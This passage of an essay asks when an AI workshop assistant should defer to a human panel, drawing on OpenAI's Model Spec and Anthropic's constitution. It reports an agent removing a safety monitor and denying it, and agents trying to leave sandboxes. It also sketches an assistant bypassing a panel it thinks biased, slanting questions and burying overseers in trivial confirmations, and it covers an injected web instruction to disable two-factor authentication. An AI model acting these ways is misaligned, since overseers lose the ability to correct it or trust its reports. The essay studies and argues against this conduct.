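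Cornelißen also describes a safeguard against overgeneralizing from a single precedent. The model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. A workshop assistant that followed this guidance would not conclude from one permitted sale that Dana could sell any file on the computer.

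The previous year's edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a fuller account of unclear instructions. It ranks sources of instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's firmest rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers, users and then weaker default guidelines. Web pages, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a source higher in the chain gives it to them. Mowshowitz considers the chain fundamentally unchanged in the new edition.

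When a web page or file contains an instruction that the user may have meant the model to follow, the model should choose among four responses:

- Ignore the instruction if it clearly has nothing to do with the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intended it and the risk is low.
- Ask if the user might have intended it but it could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise make a best guess and point out the assumption prominently.

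In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal website. The page turns out to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before it changes anything. The guidance resembles the test p × L > c without the numbers, because the model should ask when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious.

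The chain of command determines whose instructions the model should follow, but that person may not be the one whose ruling the community recognizes. Dana is the user, so Dana's request outranks anything on a web page. But Dana isn't entitled to decide who owns the template, so confirming the request with Dana would not settle the question. The model would have to realize it should consult the panel, which may not appear anywhere in the chain. The 2025 edition partly covers people outside the conversation by directing the model to prefer actions that disrupt them least. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition adds a default of following relevant social norms, which could include a workshop's habit of taking disputes to its panel.

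Mowshowitz points out that controlling side effects has moved from the highest level of the Spec to the level that users can explicitly override. He regrets this, though it may change little in practice. For the workshop, it matters whether the side effects fall on the user or somebody else, because Dana can reasonably risk losing Dana's own money but not Chen's.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim for its models as good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. The example of the changed bank details seems open to this objection, since nearly everyone would want the agent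 to ask. A case like Chen's file would be more instructive.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. It is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and the company aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with it. If other guidance conflicts with the constitution, the constitution should prevail, but someone still has to interpret it, as with any written rule. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The more a company relies on character, the more the model itself has to judge whether a conscientious person in its position would stop and ask. Rules leave less to the model's judgment in the cases their writers foresaw, but hard cases are often unforeseen.

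Published guidance is also weak evidence of what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Anthropic's Siren tests provide some evidence about asking. Agents tried to leave their sandboxes much less often when instructed to stop and report if they lacked permission, but the same instructions also specified the limits. A test of whether agents ask when permission is unclear should mix clearly allowed, clearly forbidden and unsettled cases, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by asking about everything.

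### Delays, needless questions and loaded questions

Waiting for a ruling can favor one side. Suppose the panel meets once a month, and Dana wants to sell the template at a furniture fair this weekend. If missing the fair would cost Dana $200, asking costs $205 in total. With a possible loss of $1,000, the assistant should then ask only if p exceeds 20.5%. Selling now and holding the money might be fairer than refusing, but Chen may object to any copies circulating, and holding the money would not undo that.

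Courts deal with urgent cases by making temporary orders before they decide who is right. The workshop could similarly let one panel member give provisional rulings the same day. This answers much of the objection, if the members set up the procedure before somebody needs it.

Too many questions can make the answers worthless. OpenAI's 2025 edition warns that if a model constantly asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving everything. Suppose the assistant sends the panel 100 questions a week, two of which matter. If the panel considers ten at random and approves the rest without reading them, it has about an 81% chance of missing both. The panel would be more likely to catch both if the assistant sent only the ten most doubtful cases.

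OpenAI recommends that the user and the model agree on the limits of a task in advance. For a business trip to London, for example, the model confirms the dates, the hotel's location and a total budget of $4,000 with the user, then makes the individual bookings without further questions. The workshop's members could let the assistant lend any tool worth less than $50. A general ruling about files would also save the panel from considering every template separately.

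How an assistant words a question can also influence the answer. "May I publish Dana's template?" presupposes that the template is Dana's. A better question is "Chen drew this template while Dana was logged in, and Dana wants to sell copies. Who owns it?" An assistant working for Dana has a reason to prefer the first version. It could also influence the ruling by choosing a sympathetic panel member or waiting until the copies are on sale.

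Even an honest question can leave something out, especially if the panel hears only one side, as the judge did in the bitcoin ransom case. The assistant should therefore send the question to Chen and the panel at the same time, and let Chen correct it or add facts. The panel should also be able to see the original records, so it doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

### Bad adjudicators and missing ones

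The test p × L > c assumes that the panel is always right. If the panel would give the wrong answer with probability r, asking is worthwhile when

(p − r) × L > c

For example, if the assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong and the panel has a 4% chance, asking about a $1,000 loss costs $5 and saves $60 on average. But if Dana's friends have taken over the panel and it is wrong 30% of the time, then by this test it is better to rely on the assistant.

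That conclusion is dangerous, because an assistant that stopped consulting the panel whenever it considered the panel biased would become the final adjudicator. Its estimate of r could also be wrong, especially in new kinds of cases. People often have good reason to support an institution that makes many mistakes, as Hadfield and Weingast's timber buyers did. The assistant should normally ask for a ruling, comply with it where members can undo the result, and tell all the members why it disagrees. They can then decide whether to replace the panel.

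This must have some limit. If the panel ordered the assistant to unlock the racks so that Dana's friends could take everybody's tools, the assistant should refuse. Refusing to help with an obvious abuse is different from enforcing its own verdict, for instance by locking Dana's friends out of the building. This distinction will not resolve every case, because keeping a rack locked can decide who gets a tool as effectively as unlocking it.

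Sometimes nobody has the standing to rule. The workshop's 30 payers and 40 helpers disagree about who the members are. If only the payers appointed the panel, an assistant that asks the panel whether the helpers are members has already sided with the payers. The assistant could put the question to both groups and suggest an outsider both might accept, as the Cherokee council did when it asked a federal court to interpret the treaty.

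If they refuse, the assistant still has to do something when a helper asks to borrow a saw. It could lend the saw for the afternoon, record that the loan doesn't settle whether the helper is a member, and explain that lending it was the assistant's own decision, not the workshop's rule. If it lends saws to helpers every day for a year, people may come to expect this despite the records, so it should keep reminding both groups that they haven't settled the question.
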